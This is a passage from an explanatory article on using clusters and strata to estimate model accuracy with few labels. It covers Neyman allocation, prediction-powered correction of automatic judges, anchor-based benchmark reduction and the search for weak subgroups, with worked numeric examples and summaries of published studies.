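Statisticians call clusters used in this way strata. Let Wₖ be cluster k's share of the inputs, pₖ the model's true accuracy on that cluster, and p̂ₖ its accuracy on a sample of nₖ outputs. The estimate and its variance are:

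Â = Σₖ Wₖ p̂ₖ

Var(Â) = Σₖ Wₖ² pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ

The variance formula assumes that the labels cover only a small part of each cluster. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) shows that the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many random samples.

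Suppose a test's questions split evenly between two clusters, and the model answers 95% correctly in one and 45% in the other. The model's overall accuracy is 70%. The table shows the results possible with 100 labels.

| Sampling rule | Labels in the 95% cluster | Labels in the 45% cluster | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random from all questions | about 50 | about 50 | 4.6 points |
| Random within clusters, split evenly | 50 | 50 | 3.8 points |
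| Random within clusters, more in the variable one | 30 | 70 | 3.6 points |

The first two rules differ only in whether chance affects how many labels each cluster gets. A random sample might contain 55 easy questions instead of 50, which would raise the estimate by 2.5 points. An even split removes this source of error. The third rule, called Neyman allocation, gives each cluster labels in proportion to Wₖ√(pₖ(1 − pₖ)). The square root is about 0.22 for the first cluster and 0.50 for the second, because results vary less where the model is nearly always right. Plain random sampling would need about 142 labels to match the second rule and 164 to match the third.

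The weights matter when the labels are split unevenly. With a split of 30 and 70, about 60% of the labelled outputs will be correct, so a simple average would be 10 points too low.

Now suppose the model is right 70% of the time in both clusters. Splitting the labels evenly between them then gives a standard error of 4.6 points, the same as plain random sampling. The clusters don't make the estimate more precise, but it is still unbiased. Pseudo-labels, however, can bias the estimate. If we call every output in the first cluster correct and every output in the second incorrect, our pseudo-labels are right for 75% of the outputs in the original example but only 50% here. We would also estimate the model's accuracy at 50% instead of 70%, however many outputs we clustered.

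Labels also reveal the change that the dispersion score missed in the old building, where blue and black wires had swapped meanings. Suppose an electrician groups a large set of photographs by the classifier's predictions and checks 10 from the blue-wire group, 10 from the black-wire group and 80 from the groups for other parts. All 20 wire predictions are wrong, and the estimated accuracy is close to the true 76%, with a standard error of about 2 points. The standard error would be 4.3 points if the electrician checked 100 photographs chosen at random.

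### Clusters that save the most labels

The number of labels saved depends on how much accuracy differs between clusters. In the first example, the variance of a single label is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, 0.0625 comes from the difference between the clusters and 0.1475 from variation within them. Sampling each cluster in proportion to its size removes the 0.0625, leaving 0.1475.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, prove that the best clusters for proportional sampling minimise k-means inertia computed only on the model's probability of being right on each item. These probabilities aren't known in advance, so the team used confidence scores instead. They estimated the accuracy of a version of CLIP on many image classification tasks, with ten clusters for each. Clusters based on the model's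 own confidence generally worked better than clusters of its image embeddings, and clusters based on a stronger model's confidence worked better still.

The number of labels saved varied widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. On Dmlab Frames it saved none, because CLIP was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

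In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on language models. They took outputs that people had already judged, hid the judgements, and let each method select a quarter of them to reveal. The strata were ten bins of scores from an automatic judge. On three sets of human preferences, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher without the bins. On AttributedQA, where people judged whether the cited evidence supported an answer, removing the bins almost tripled the error for one of the 19 systems.

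The team then shuffled the judge's scores at random, so the bins were no longer related to quality. The error was about the same as without bins, as the theory predicts for irrelevant clusters.

Finer clusters can increase error when labels are few. The preference set HelpSteer3 has four groups of tasks, so splitting each into ten bins made 40 strata. With 100 labels, 30 of those strata received only two each, and five bins per group gave a lower error. Topics, or clusters of solution methods like those Goudarzi and colleagues found, can also serve as strata if the model does better on some than on others.

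### The risk of uneven allocation

Neyman allocation requires knowing which clusters are most variable before labelling. If someone guesses wrong and puts 70 labels in the 95% cluster and 30 in the 45% cluster, the standard error rises to 4.7 points, slightly higher than if the clusters were ignored. The estimate remains unbiased.

Fogliato and colleagues found that Neyman allocation based on raw confidence could do worse than plain random sampling. It was reliable when they used the stronger model's confidence and calibrated it, adjusting the scores to match actual accuracy. But they calibrated using the labels for half of each dataset, which a user with only 100 labels would not have.

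Liu and colleagues used the judge's scores to predict which bins would vary most, and gave those bins more labels. Compared with proportional sampling, this reduced the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but the change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave every answer in the top bin a near-certain score for good support, so that bin received five labels instead of 25, although people had accepted only 77% of its answers.

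Another option is to use some labels in a pilot that measures each cluster's variability. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) treats the pilot's size as a trade-off, since too small a pilot gives poor estimates and too large a pilot leaves few labels to allocate. A pilot can also bias the results. If the first few labels in a cluster all happen to be "correct", the cluster looks uniform and gets few further labels, so those first labels keep a large weight. If they had included a mistake, the cluster would have received more labels and the mistake would have counted for less.

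When Liu and colleagues simply averaged the pilot and later labels in each bin, the estimates for AttributedQA were biased by up to 1.83 points. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 75% to 91% of the time. Formulas that avoid the bias exist, but they removed most of the benefit in these tests.

A better estimate for each system does not guarantee a better ranking. With 250 labels per system, proportional sampling identified the best of the 19 systems 99.1% of the time, compared with 97.2% for allocation by predicted variability. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling.

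### Correcting an automatic judge

So far, the judge's scores have only determined which outputs to label. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses them in the estimate, with human labels to correct the judge's bias. Let f̄(all) be the judge's average score for all outputs, f̄(sample) its average for a random sample, and Ȳ the average human label in the same sample. The estimate is:

θ̂ = f̄(all) + [Ȳ − f̄(sample)]

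Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. People label a random sample of 100 and accept 70, while the judge accepts 78 of the same 100. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about 8 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 80 − 8 = 72%. If the judge wrongly accepted nine answers in the sample and wrongly rejected one, the standard error of this estimate is about 3.1 points, compared with 4.6 for the human labels alone.

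A bad judge can make the estimate less precise. If it accepted 80% of answers at random, the standard error would be 6.1 points. A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore adds a weight λ, which it chooses from the data:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ[f̄(all) − f̄(sample)]

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge.

A judge may also be reliable on some questions and not on others. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, contrast a question about the capital of France with one about the best way to cook a hamburger. Their method makes a separate correction in each cluster, with its own λₖ:

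θ̂ = Σₖ Wₖ {Ȳₖ + λₖ[f̄ₖ(all) − f̄ₖ(sample)]}

Suppose half the questions are factual and the judge is unbiased on those, but it accepts open-ended answers at a rate 20 points too high. The right overall correction is 10 points. A random sample of 100 questions that happened to include 60 open-ended ones would give a correction of about 12 points. Stratified sampling fixes the number of open-ended questions at 50. Fisch and colleagues prove that, for estimating an average from large samples, the stratified version is at least as precise as PPI++.

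However, stratifying the outputs and correcting for the judge's scores have overlapping benefits. On the preference sets, Liu and colleagues found that correction reduced the mean squared error by 5% to 38% when they had not used the scores to form strata. After they divided the outputs into ten bins by score, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels, reduced it by only 1% to 3.5%. On AttributedQA, this reduction was at most 5.3%. Topic clusters make less use of the judge's scores than score bins do, so correction probably helps more when the strata are topics.

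### One example per cluster

Labelling only the most typical example in each cluster gives up the protection that random sampling provides. Suppose a test has 100 clusters of equal size, each with 90% ordinary questions near the centre and 10% unusual ones at the edge. A model that gets every ordinary question right and every unusual one wrong has an accuracy of 90%. Labelling the question nearest each centre gives an estimate of 100%, and the error can't be detected from those labels. Labelling one random question per cluster gives an estimate of 90% on average, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

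*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) uses typical examples to make benchmarks smaller. The answer keys already exist, so the aim is mainly to avoid running a model on thousands of questions. The method represents each question by which earlier models got it right, so questions that the same models solved end up in the same cluster. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which k-means forms 100 clusters and the question nearest each centre becomes an "anchor". The estimated benchmark score is the model's average result on the anchors, weighted by cluster size.

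On MMLU, the best method in *tinyBenchmarks* used 100 questions, less than 1% of the test, and had an average error of under 2 points. For a model with 70% accuracy, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.7 points, and reducing that to 2 points would take about 330 questions. According to the paper, clustering on earlier models' results can be unreliable.

A score estimated from anchor questions can be far off when a new model is better than all the earlier ones. Suppose every earlier model failed the same 30% of the questions. Those questions have identical results, so k-means puts them in one cluster and a single anchor question represents them. If the new model solves half of them, they should add 15 points to its score. The anchor adds either 0 or 30, so the estimate is off by 15 points from this cluster alone.

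In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods of predicting a new model's full benchmark score from its answers to at most 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, the main method from *tinyBenchmarks* reduced the average error by 29.9% compared with a simple average over random questions. Choosing questions at random and using a regression to predict the full score from the answers reduced it by 37.2%. The regression learned from earlier models' results, so the gain came from those results rather than from a careful choice of questions.

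When the new models were better than the earlier ones, none of the existing methods consistently beat the simple average. Only a method that Zhang and colleagues adapted from statistics, which closely resembles PPI, did so consistently, and its gains were modest. It predicts the new model's result on every question from the earlier models' results, then uses a random sample to correct the predictions.

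Anchors can also fail on familiar models. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) tested anchors on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Even on the models whose results had determined the anchors, the typical error was 8.1 points with anchors and 4.0 with random questions. Replacing the weighted average with a regression greatly improved the anchor method across their benchmarks. They also developed a better way to choose questions, but they warn against using it on models much stronger or weaker than the earlier ones, because such models may pass or fail every question chosen.

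*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the scores of 27 newly released models on whole benchmarks. Using a few of a new model's own scores improved the predictions more than adding more earlier models did.

### Finding weak areas

Clusters can also help find groups of inputs on which a model does badly. Suppose a hospital's classifier reads 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 come from a portable scanner. It is right on 98% of the ordinary scans but only 60% of the portable ones, for an overall accuracy of 94.2%. If the hospital labels 100 random scans, about ten will be portable, so the accuracy estimate for that group has a standard error of about 15 points. If clustering separates the two groups, the hospital can instead label 50 scans from each, which reduces the standard error for the portable scans to about 7 points. The standard error of the overall estimate also falls, from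 2.3 points to 1.9.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduced GEORGE, a method for classes that contain unrecorded subgroups. GEORGE clusters the features of a trained classifier and measures its accuracy on each cluster. The lowest of these accuracies was a useful approximation of the accuracy on the worst real subgroup. GEORGE then trains a new classifier to do better on the worst cluster, which improved accuracy on the worst subgroup in tests on four datasets. The method still needs the correct class of each training example, because its clusters replace only the subgroup labels.

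*EvalTree* (2025) looks for weak areas in language models, using benchmarks that already have answer keys:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question tests.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a point.
3. k-means splits the questions into clusters, then splits each cluster again, which produces a tree of increasingly narrow skills.
4. A language model names each branch, and the answer key shows how well the tested model does on it.

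Clustering descriptions of skills should help group questions that look different but need the same ability. For example, a question about train speeds and one about recipes may both test ratios, though clustering by wording would place them far apart. If the language model's descriptions are wrong, this would only make the branches less useful, since the accuracy on each branch would still come from the answer key.

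Narrow branches contain fewer questions, so the accuracy measured on them is less certain. If a model is right 70% of the time, the standard error is 2.3 points on a branch of 400 questions and 9.2 points on a branch of 25.

Searching many clusters for the weakest one makes this problem worse. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of 20 clusters, and someone labels ten outputs from each. There is a 92% chance that at least one cluster will score 60% or less, although none is weak. The remedy is to label a new random sample from any cluster that looks weak. A cluster with a true accuracy of 80% has only about a 0.1% chance of scoring 60% or less on 50 new labels.
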